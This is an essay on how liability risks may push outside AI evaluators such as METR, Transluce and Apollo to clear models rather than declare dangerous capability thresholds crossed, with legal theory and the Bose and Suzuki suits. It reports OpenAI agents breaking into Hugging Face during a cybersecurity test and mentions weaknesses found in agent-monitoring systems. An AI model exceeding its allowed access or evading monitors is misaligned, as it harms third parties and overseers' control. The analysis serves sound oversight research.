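# Asymmetric liability and AI evaluators' reluctance to declare that a capability threshold has been crossed

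## Two errors an evaluator can make, and who can sue over each

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards, a report or a pause under a law or a developer's own policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all written such policies. Typical thresholds concern help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model's capacity to act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the hope behind the early versions, which was that testers would find weaker "precursor" abilities while the developer still had time to build protections before the dangerous ability arrived. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay its release and oblige the developer to pay for more security, and it may lead customers and regulators to see the product as dangerous.

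Developers test their own models, but outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test them too. Here, "evaluator" means an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews its risks and reports a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for an industry of evaluators, some for profit and some not, with deep access to information that developers keep private. According to the paper, developers now usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and a developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published. The paper also treats payment by the company under review as a threat to independence, and calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a friendly auditor, and an urgent search for other ways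 to pay evaluators. An evaluator can thus depend on the developer for both its fee and its access to the model.

An evaluator can declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or clear the model by reporting that it has not. A false alarm is declaring a crossing that did not happen, and a missed crossing is clearing a model that did cross.

Missed crossings are hard to avoid because it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts after a project called Naptime gave it better tools, so an evaluator who had cleared it on the first result would have badly underestimated it.

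An evaluator can raise a false alarm by inferring too much from a test result. A model that completes a task in front of the tester can clearly do that task, but thresholds concern harm in the world, which tests measure only indirectly. A model might score well on written questions about viruses and still be of little use to somebody in a laboratory. A developer's lawyers would attack the inference from the test to the world.

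### The argument

The claim under examination is that the law of liability pushes evaluators towards clearing. It needs four premises:

1. A developer can bring a costly suit over a false alarm.
2. The victims of a missed crossing rarely sue the evaluator.
3. Evaluators change their findings in response to the suits they expect.
4. No other pressure offsets this.

The premise about developers is plausible. A false alarm has one obvious loser, the developer, which learns of the loss at once, can put a figure on it and already employs lawyers. That doesn't show that honest testers have much to fear from such a plaintiff. The loudspeaker maker Bose and the carmaker Suzuki both sued Consumers Union, the American product-testing organisation, over unfavourable reviews, and those suits are a good test of whether they do. The legal position of METR and other AI evaluators in 2026 is another good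 test, and it also bears on the victims' side.

Victims of a missed crossing are in a much weaker position. They may be numerous and scattered, and may never learn that an evaluator looked at the model. They would also have to show that a different finding would have prevented the harm, even though the immediate cause was probably a hacker or a terrorist. Lawyers call this asymmetric liability, which means that one of two errors is much more likely than the other to bring a suit, or costs much more.

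Most of the evidence on whether people change their findings for fear of being sued comes from other professions. Auditors must decide whether to warn that a company may fail. Doctors order tests and procedures to protect themselves, which is the best-known form of defensive practice. A practice is defensive when someone chooses it to reduce the risk of a suit rather than to serve the client or the public. Banks, auditors and people required to report child abuse have legal protection when they report, so their conduct shows what happens when the fear of one kind of suit shrinks.

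In auditing and medicine, most suits concern missed warnings, so fear of liability pushes professionals towards warning too much. Evidence from these fields can show how strongly professionals respond to liability, but it cannot by itself show that AI evaluators clear models too readily, because that depends on who can sue.

The argument also assumes that no other pressure offsets this one, which is probably its most contestable part. Credit-rating agencies are a test case for both this assumption and the response to lawsuits, because they take fees from the companies whose bonds they grade and their liability changed in 2010. Fees seem unlikely to supply an offsetting pressure. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a study of the outside experts whom companies hire to keep them within the law, finds that these experts gain by not being too strict, since leniency keeps revenue coming in. In *The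 Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) lists the same dependence among the known flaws of making professionals liable for their clients' wrongs, along with the worry that they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing the wrong.

### The cut-off probability

A small model makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability, on the evaluator's evidence, that the AI model has crossed the threshold. Let c_f be what the evaluator expects to lose if it declares and turns out to be wrong, and c_m what it expects to lose if it clears and turns out to be wrong. Declaring goes wrong only when there was no crossing, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_f. Clearing costs p × c_m. The evaluator declares when clearing is the more expensive choice:

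p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability, or how likely a crossing must seem before the evaluator declares it. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The same formula gives the right cut-off for society when applied to the harm each error does to everyone. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 9. The cut-off is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, so an evaluator who served the public would declare a crossing whenever its probability exceeded 10%.

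Suppose a false alarm gives the evaluator a 20% chance of a $10m loss, and a missed crossing gives it a 1% chance of the same loss. Its expected costs are then $2m for a false alarm (c_f) and $0.1m for a missed crossing (c_m), so its cut-off is 2/2.1, or about 0.95. These figures, like the 1 and 9 used for society, are illustrative and not based on data.

With these numbers, the evaluator clears every model whose chance of having crossed the threshold is between 10% and 95%, although the public would want a declaration for all of them. At even odds, the public loses an average of 4.5 units if the evaluator clears the model and half a unit if it declares a crossing. Expressed as odds, the public wants a declaration at 1 to 9, while the evaluator waits for 20 to 1, which is 180 times higher.

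An evaluator cannot lose more than it owns plus whatever its insurer will pay, so once damages reach that limit, a worse catastrophe adds nothing to c_m. A missed crossing could kill a great many people, and the rare suit over it would then be for far more than $10m. In the formula, with a 1% chance of a suit, damages of $1.8bn would bring the evaluator's cut-off back down to 0.10. But a small evaluator is likely to reach its limit long before $1.8bn.

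The formula also shows how large an offsetting pressure would have to be. If a missed crossing cost the evaluator $2m in reputation on top of the expected suits, the cut-off would fall to about 0.49. That is a big improvement but still far from 0.10, which would take $17.9m. Non-financial harms can also count towards c_m. Staff who would regard a missed crossing as a personal disaster would raise c_m substantially even without the threat of a lawsuit, and an evaluator with many such staff might behave quite well.

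The model omits at least one thing that would make the evaluator more reluctant to declare. In the model, declaring costs the evaluator money only when the declaration is false, but a developer may also drop or sue an evaluator over a correct warning. Call this extra cost k. The evaluator now declares only when p exceeds (c_f + k)/(c_f + c_m). In the example, a k of $0.1m raises the cut-off to 1, so the evaluator never declares. A wrong clearance costs it only $0.1m in expectation, and it has no reason to accept a sure loss of the same size to avoid one.

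It also leaves out the option of saying nothing definite. An evaluator can report that its results are inconclusive, ask for more time, or describe the tests without drawing a conclusion. Such a report may be honest, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether the evaluator is being cautious or protecting itself.

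### Where the idea comes from

Legal scholars worked out the main idea in the case of government officials, at a time when American courts were redrawing officials' immunity from suit. Judges usually defended immunity by arguing that the fear of suits makes officials timid. Judge Learned Hand argued in 1949 that nobody can tell a good claim from a bad one until after a trial, so exposure to suits would wear down honest officials along with dishonest ones. (The extra cost k is a version of the same worry.) Mashaw, in *Civil Liability of Government Officers* (1978), observed that this reasoning assumed that suits over action would discourage officials more than suits over inaction would spur them on, and that no court had squarely examined this assumption.

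Mashaw thought the assumption was about right for enforcement. An official who wrongly searches a building or wrongly announces that a product is dangerous faces familiar claims such as trespass or libel, and the link between the act and the harm is plain. An official who does nothing is better protected, because a court is likely to hold that somebody else caused the harm and that the decision to enforce was discretionary, so there was no duty to act. One of Mashaw's cases concerns a grocer named Smith, who sat on a federal jury that found for the plaintiff in a civil-rights case. People who resented the verdict harassed Smith's customers and organised a boycott, which was a federal crime, but the federal prosecutor did not act and the business collapsed.

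In licensing, the part of Mashaw's article that matters most for AI evaluators, liability can push officials either way. Mashaw compared several jobs of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When it inspects drug factories, a negligent refusal costs the manufacturer profits that it can prove, whereas a patient who later takes a bad pill can hardly prove that a better inspection would have caught the problem. Liability there would push inspectors to approve. When the FDA certifies individual batches of vaccine, liability pushes it to refuse. A manufacturer has little to gain from publicly disputing one rejected batch, and an injured patient can point to the batch that the agency passed. One plaintiff won $2m from the United States over a batch of polio vaccine. Mashaw's rule of thumb is that the more closely officials approve the specific thing that does the harm, the more exposed they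 are to liability for approving it.

It is not obvious which of these an AI evaluator resembles. It examines one model, much as the FDA examines one batch, and Mashaw added that the little law there was on private testing laboratories pointed towards liability for negligent certification. Both points count against the premise that victims rarely sue. But a vaccine injures the patient directly, while a dangerous AI model will often do its damage through a criminal who misuses it, which raises the same causation problem as in enforcement. A model that caused harm autonomously would be more like the bad batch. The direction of the skew therefore has to be argued from the details of the evaluator's job rather than from the general theory.

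Mashaw also gave the hypothetical example of a landowner who, after a rezoning request fails, asks for a rehearing and meanwhile sues each planning commissioner for $1m. The suit gives the commissioners a personal reason to satisfy the landowner, and Mashaw expected officials in that position to favour whichever side could credibly threaten to sue. A developer that returns to an evaluator every few months with a new model is in much the same position as the landowner.

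Peter Schuck's book *Suing Government* (1983) shifted attention to the individual official and what Schuck called the official's "decisional calculus". In *Black Robes and Blacker Boxes* (1984), a review of the book, Cass gives the example of a remedy that is meant to stop police from arresting innocent people but may push arrests below the level society wants. To avoid this problem, Schuck proposed letting people sue the government instead of the officer.

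*Policymakers in the dock* (Schuck, 2011), a Hoover Institution essay, restates the theory. It says that an official who faces "asymmetric risks of criticism and liability" can hold back, delay, hide behind the letter of a rule, or pick the option that carries the least personal risk. Its example is a social worker deciding whether to take a child from a troubled home. Criticism and suits are more likely if the child stays and is abused than if the child goes needlessly into foster care, so in close cases the social worker removes the child. Here the skew favours intervention, the reverse of what the argument predicts for AI evaluators. The mechanism is the same, but a different error is more likely to draw a complaint.

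Cass was sympathetic to the book but found it abstract, and counted eight books and one article as its main empirical support on how officials behave. Cass accepted that this was probably the best material available at the time. Rosenthal later raised a more serious objection in *Defending Qualified Immunity*. American public employees rarely face a credible threat of personal liability, since their employers almost always cover the cost, so if officials are timid, the fear of paying damages may have little to do with it. An independent evaluator has no government employer to cover the cost. Unless insurance or a contract shifts it, the organisation that signs the finding also pays for the suit, so the theory arguably fits evaluators better than the officials for whom Mashaw and Schuck devised it.

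*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) moved the discussion from officials to private firms. It defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. The standard example is an auditor who refuses to sign a company's accounts, and an evaluator whose clearance a developer needs before release would be another. Gatekeeper theory answers the worry about offsetting pressures by appealing to reputation. As *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) explains the argument, a gatekeeper with many clients would be foolish to ruin its reputation for one of them. Some scholars have held that auditors' reputations make liability to third parties unnecessary.

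AI evaluators may not meet the condition of having many clients. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a single developer may account for a large share of an evaluator's work. A reputation for toughness may also please the public but put off the next client.

The accounting scandals around 2001 gave the theory a rough test. Coffee (2002), in *Understanding Enron*, argues that during the 1990s the expected liability cost to gatekeepers of going along with misbehaving managers fell while the benefits rose, and that companies then manipulated and restated their earnings more often. The premise that gatekeepers respond to the threat of suits would predict this pattern, but because liability and benefits changed together, we cannot tell from this episode whether gatekeepers were responding to a lower risk of suits or to higher fees. Cunningham adds that liability can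 also drive gatekeepers away from useful work. Auditors, for example, long resisted any undertaking to look for fraud because they could then be sued for doing it badly. An AI evaluator would be acting similarly if it ran tests but declined to say whether the model had crossed any threshold.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would legally protect good-faith AI safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They add that this protection should avoid "a liability gap". In the model's terms, the safe harbors lower c_f, and avoiding a liability gap means not lowering c_m as well.

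## METR and other AI evaluators in 2026: what developers and victims could sue over

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

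METR describes the right to redact more broadly, writing in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. In the end, METR was able to share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

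METR's earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. That is reassuring, although reviewers who know the company has a veto may write a milder first draft.

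OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published the most detailed public terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which covers a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

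A model might cross a capability threshold months before its release, while only the developer's staff can use it. Under the restriction on internal models, Transluce could then warn the committee but not the public.

The contracts appear to be unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how far they limit the risk of a suit. Transluce's list contains no liability cap, waiver or indemnity, but Transluce does not present the list as complete. METR, at least, had legal advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) on the agreements for an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

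### What a developer could sue over

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have sued an outside evaluator over a finding or publicly threatened to do so. The only guide is general American law, which varies from state to state.

Breach of contract is probably the easiest claim to prove. The developer must show that the evaluator broke a promise and that this caused a loss both sides could have foreseen when they signed. The obvious promise is confidentiality. If METR published a passage that Anthropic had redacted, or Transluce published results about an internal model, the developer could win without showing that the finding was wrong. The First Amendment would not help the evaluator much. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that it did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret.

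A developer might struggle to calculate the profits it lost through such a breach, but it could ask a judge to block publication or order the return of documents. If the information was a trade secret, federal law also allows damages for the developer's losses and the evaluator's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful and malicious.

This claim is just as strong when the warning is correct, so in the model above it belongs in k, the extra cost of declaring, rather than in c_f. An evaluator can keep k low by submitting its draft and accepting the redactions, but its warning may then lack the evidence that would persuade people.

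An accidental leak could lead to the same claim. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A leak can happen whether the evaluator declares that a threshold has been crossed or clears the model, so the risk by itself shouldn't bias the finding. But a developer angry about a warning may sue over a leak it would otherwise have forgiven.

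Professional negligence is a closer match for a false alarm. A developer that has a contract with the evaluator can usually show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care. It must then prove that the evaluator was less careful than a reasonably competent one, and that the false alarm caused the loss. Damages could be large because they might include profits lost during months of delay and the cost of safeguards the model did not need. However, many states bar one business from suing another in negligence over purely financial losses that their contract could have covered, and the exceptions for professionals vary by state.

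It is also unclear what a reasonably competent AI evaluator does. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Each side in a negligence case could easily find an expert to support its view of good practice.

The developer would also have to prove that the model had not crossed the threshold, which is as hard in court as it is in testing. Even if the developer presented many tests that the model failed, the evaluator could answer that the model would have done better with better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did. This uncertainty makes evaluators likely to miss a crossing, but it also protects an evaluator who warns of one.

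Product disparagement, or trade libel, covers false statements that put customers off a product. A developer suing an evaluator has to prove that the evaluator stated a falsehood as fact, that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was (actual malice), and usually that the statement led to identifiable lost sales. The developer might also sue for defamation if the statement hurt its own reputation, but a prominent company will normally have to prove actual malice there too.

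Careful wording makes these claims even harder to prove. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic could hardly prove this false, because a crossing might have been plausible on the evidence even if the models had not crossed the threshold.

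The developer could also claim interference with business, for example if a customer cancelled an order after reading the evaluator's report. The developer would have to show that the evaluator knew about the contract and intentionally and improperly disrupted it, and could then recover the lost profits. Truthful information generally does not count as improper interference, and courts usually don't let a company avoid the limits on defamation suits by relabeling the same complaint. This claim probably adds little unless the evaluator also lied or disclosed confidential information.

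A developer that sues over the accuracy of a finding has to let the evaluator's lawyers look for evidence in its files, and they would ask for internal test results and staff emails about the model. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it would presumably be reluctant to sue over the same information, even if the judge restricted who could see it.

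This suggests that the earlier example's 20% chance of a suit over a wrongly declared crossing is too high for an evaluator like METR. If the chance is instead 1%, the same as for a missed crossing, both expected costs are $0.1m and the cut-off is 0.5. That is far better than 0.95 but still five times the public's 0.10. Equal liability for the two errors therefore still leaves the evaluator's cut-off too high when a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a wrongly declared one.

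Even a weak suit can be expensive to defend. METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, but most evaluators have much less. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent testing as unpredictable and insufficient. An evaluator funded one grant at a time might withdraw a finding rather than pay lawyers for two years.

### What a cap, waiver or indemnity would do

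A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. In the original example, where the chance of a suit is 20%, a $1m cap would reduce c_f from $2m to $0.2m and the cut-off from 0.95 to about 0.67. Lowering the cut-off to the public's 0.10 would require a cap of about $56,000. If the developer waived its claims altogether, c_f would be zero, and an evaluator who considered only lawsuits would declare that the threshold had been crossed on the slightest suspicion.

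These figures assume that the cap holds and that it covers the cost of defending a suit, which caps on damages often do not. Caps work best against ordinary negligence and breach of contract. Commercial contracts often exempt breaches of confidentiality from the cap or give them a higher limit, so evaluators may have the least protection against the confidentiality claim, which is the easiest to prove. Courts are often unwilling to enforce a cap or waiver when the wrongdoing was deliberate. California's Civil Code, for instance, voids clauses that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. A cap may therefore offer little protection against a disparagement claim, where the developer alleges a knowing or reckless falsehood.

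Many commercial contracts cap liability at the fees paid. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so the two sides would have to agree on another figure.

An evaluator's lawyer would naturally ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the evaluator's losses from suits by victims. This would protect the evaluator, but it would also lower c_m. If c_m fell to zero while the developer kept its own right to sue, the cut-off would rise to 1, and the evaluator would have no legal reason in the model to declare. If the developer also waived its own claims, both costs would be zero and lawsuits would no longer influence the evaluator's decision.

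An evaluator can also agree to indemnify the developer. Companies often require their suppliers to cover third-party claims that result from the supplier's carelessness. If an evaluator had signed such a clause, victims could sue the developer for negligent release, and the developer could recover part of the cost from the evaluator that had cleared the model.

A developer might bring a claim of this kind even without an indemnity, by arguing that it released the model because the evaluator negligently cleared it. This weakens the premise that only scattered victims could sue over a missed crossing. The evaluator could reasonably reply that the developer built the model and knew it better than any outsider. Still, the developer might sue over either error and has the money to do so, so a cap on what it can recover would probably lower c_m along with c_f.

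### What victims could sue over

A victim who sues the evaluator directly has no contract with it, so the victim must first show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. Whether that duty exists depends largely on whether the harm was financial or physical.

The classic case on financial harm is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accountants at Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent. They knew the importer would show the certificate to lenders, but not that Ultramares would be one of them. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Cardozo held that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for negligence, because professionals would then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and gross carelessness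 might be evidence of fraud. Many states now also allow negligence suits by a limited group who the professional knew would rely on the work.

Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would lose a suit against the evaluator even under the more generous rule. A hospital chain that lost money to hackers would probably never have read the evaluator's report, let alone relied on it. A bank would have a much better case if it bought access to the model after the evaluator had prepared a report to guide that purchase.

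For physical harm, courts often turn to section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It concerns someone who undertakes a service for another and should recognise that third parties need it for their protection. If they carry out the service carelessly, an injured third party can sue in any of these situations:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
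- the person had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party;
- the harm occurred because the client or the third party relied on the service.

The rule applies to unpaid services too, so charging no fee would not protect METR or Transluce. Someone injured in an attack with a biological weapon could argue that the developer had relied on the evaluator's clearance when it released the model. The argument would be strong if the developer had cut back its own testing because it trusted the evaluator, but weak in a case like METR's work at Anthropic, which supplements the company's own risk assessment. An evaluator that fails to notice a danger also usually leaves the risk unchanged.

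Courts have let injured people sue testers before. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a court allowed a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, over an extinguisher that exploded after the laboratory had approved it. More recently, after the collapse of a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had approved the company's quality controls. In 2021, a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent.

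The French case shows that scattered victims can organise against a certifier when the manufacturer has no money left. The leading AI developers are rich, so victims of a moderate AI accident have little reason to sue a nonprofit evaluator. They would have more reason after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer, although the evaluator would probably have too little money to compensate many of them. Victims who established that the evaluator owed them a duty would still have to prove causation.

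As of early December 2026, no victim appears to have sued an outside evaluator for clearing a dangerous AI model. This fits the premise about victims, but the record is short and few incidents have involved an evaluator's clearance.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

A developer that dislikes a finding can put pressure on evaluators without going to court, mainly by controlling their access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets what it asks for, and sets the scope of the work by Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. On December 4, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according to Apollo, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite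 conclusion.

A developer that limits access can thus get an inconclusive report without threatening anyone. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which at least lets readers see why a conclusion is missing. Mowshowitz quotes another of its terms, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against errors based on gossip, but if an employee privately tells Apollo about a dangerous ability, OpenAI can make the claim much harder to publish by refusing to confirm it.

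Fees matter less for some evaluators than the general theory of gatekeepers suggests. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. METR might be able to buy that use with donations, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or to Anthropic's internal records, so it could lose its most important input without losing any income.

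Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, has a project that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but a possible takeover creates a similar conflict, because an evaluator's owners may hesitate to offend a potential buyer that could make them rich.

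Evaluators also work with the same developers over long periods. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR listed seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and monitoring systems. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

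Some of METR's work also needs companies to volunteer. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for taking part in a process that gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. A company that disliked the result could decline to take part next time, even if METR were immune from lawsuits.

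METR has nevertheless published many findings unfavorable to developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research, and it expected the company to revise the public version of its report. In March, METR staff found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and in October they found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system.

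METR also spoke up after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 30 its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

The finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold comes closest to the kind of declaration that evaluators would avoid if the argument is right. METR published it when it thought a crossing was only plausible, a far lower bar than 95%. Publishing was easier, however, because METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low and because it published in November about models from July, too late to delay their original release. A declaration that stopped a release worth billions of dollars would be a harder test of METR's willingness to publish.

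So far METR has not lost access because of its warnings. Anthropic gave it much deeper access five months after the critical review in May, and OpenAI made METR one of its four evaluators about seven weeks after Painter's testimony. By then both companies had publicly promised to work with outside evaluators, and dropping the best-known one would have embarrassed them. An evaluator that has no such promise to rely on, and lacks METR's donors and reputation, may risk more by issuing similar warnings.

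## Manufacturers against a product tester: Bose, Suzuki and Consumers Union

AI developers have not yet sued evaluators over their findings, but manufacturers have often sued product testers. Consumers Union, the American nonprofit that publishes the magazine *Consumer Reports*, fought at least five such suits between 1971 and 2004. It takes no advertising and buys its test products from ordinary shops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*, its president said in 2004 that in its 68 years it had never lost a product-defamation case or paid damages in one. Some of the wins took many years and cost millions of dollars, so the record should be less reassuring to AI evaluators than it first appears.

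### Bose and the wandering instruments

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed 24 loudspeakers, including the unconventional Bose 901. The reviewer wrote that individual instruments heard through the Bose seemed to grow to gigantic size and "tended to wander about the room". Bose asked for a retraction, did not get one, and sued in 1971.

The trial judge, sitting without a jury, rejected most of Bose's complaints. For example, the magazine had said that the speaker needed a huge amount of power, and the judge found that neither side had trustworthy evidence about this. Bose had the burden of proof, so it lost that claim. The magazine had also said that the sound moved "about the room", but the judge found that it moved along the wall between the speakers. The reviewer testified that "about the room" had meant "along the wall". The judge did not believe this, and concluded that the magazine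 had published a falsehood knowingly or recklessly.

In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc.*, Chief Judge Caffrey (1981) then calculated how much the false phrase had cost Bose. The company sold 3,780 systems in the last eight months of 1970, and Caffrey estimated that it would have sold 4,878 without the review. He attributed about three quarters of the shortfall, or 824 systems, to the phrase. At $129 of lost income each, that came to $106,296. He added $9,000 for the time Bose's founder had spent reassuring dealers, for a total of $115,296 before interest.

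The sum was small because damages for product disparagement cover only financial losses that the maker can prove. An AI developer whose release was delayed by three months could probably prove far larger losses. Caffrey also held it against Consumers Union that it had refused to say which recordings it had played, so Bose could not use them to show customers that the review was wrong.

An appeals court reversed the judgment for Bose, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Bose needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. The Court thought that the reviewer had described an odd sound badly and later made poor excuses for the description, but that this did not prove he knew of the mistake when the magazine went to print. The Court also told appeals judges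 in such cases to examine the whole record themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge on malice.

An evaluator would therefore not lose a disparagement suit over an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness alone. However, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the actual malice standard applies to product disparagement, because Bose did not contest the point on appeal.

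### Suzuki and the redesigned course

The Suzuki case is closer to a dispute over a capability threshold, because it was about how hard a tester may push a product to make it fail. In 1988 Consumers Union drove the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport-utility vehicle, more than three dozen times through its standard course, which simulates an emergency swerve. The professional drivers rated it the best of the vehicles tested and saw "no tendency to tip up". But the testers had reason to worry, because the same Samurai had earlier fallen onto its side at low speed while they were breaking it in.

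The technical director, David Pittle, then took the wheel, and the Samurai tipped up after nine more runs and a departure from the marked route. The staff laid out a new "short course" with sharper turns to reproduce Pittle's path, and the Samurai tipped up there too. In July 1988 the magazine rated it "Not Acceptable".

Suzuki did not sue until 1996, after the magazine's 60th-anniversary issue repeated the verdict. By then the company no longer sold the Samurai in the United States. It asked for $60m.

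Much of the evidence for malice came from the tester's own tapes and files, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* lists the main items:

- After the Samurai passed the standard test, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Irwin Landau, remarked: "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."
- Staff cheered when a driver tipped the Samurai on the new course.
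- Landau drafted the "Not Acceptable" review before the other vehicles had finished the new course.
- The federal road-safety agency concluded in September 1988 that the tests had no scientific basis, and Consumers Union refused to reconsider them.
- Consumers Union had overextended itself financially, which Suzuki presented as a motive for a sensational story.

Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) answered several of these points. Staff had also cheered runs by Pittle in which nothing tipped, and the only witness to Landau's remark was a disaffected former employee. There was no evidence that anyone had told the testers to skew the results.

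Judge Alicemarie Stotler dismissed the suit in May 2000. She considered it natural for a safety tester to suspect a vehicle before testing it, and she did not think that a wish to sell magazines or a disagreement with the government proved malice. In June 2002, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed her decision two to one and ordered a trial. Tannenbaum (2003) reported in *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* that the majority thought it plausible that Consumers Union had rigged a test for its own financial benefit.

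The full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit narrowly refused to rehear *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.* in May 2003. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, joined by ten colleagues. He stressed that the original, roughly 6,500-word article had told readers that the Samurai did well on the standard course and that the testers had then made the course harder. He wrote that forcing such a candid publisher to face a jury would be "the death of consumer ratings", and he expected the ruling to harm any research group that criticised corporate interests. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

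The majority's view should worry AI evaluators, because they routinely make a test harder after a pass and would otherwise miss abilities like GPT-4 Turbo's. A developer's lawyer could describe each extra attempt as rigging and read the team's chat messages to the jury. Having to disclose its own internal files may deter a developer from suing, but in this case disclosure hurt the tester.

Kozinski's defence also depends on full disclosure, which an AI evaluator may be unable to offer. If the developer has redacted the test methods, readers cannot see what the evaluator changed. A court would presumably have little sympathy for a developer that complained about an omission it had demanded. But the evaluator would still have to explain its methods to the court instead of pointing to a published account.

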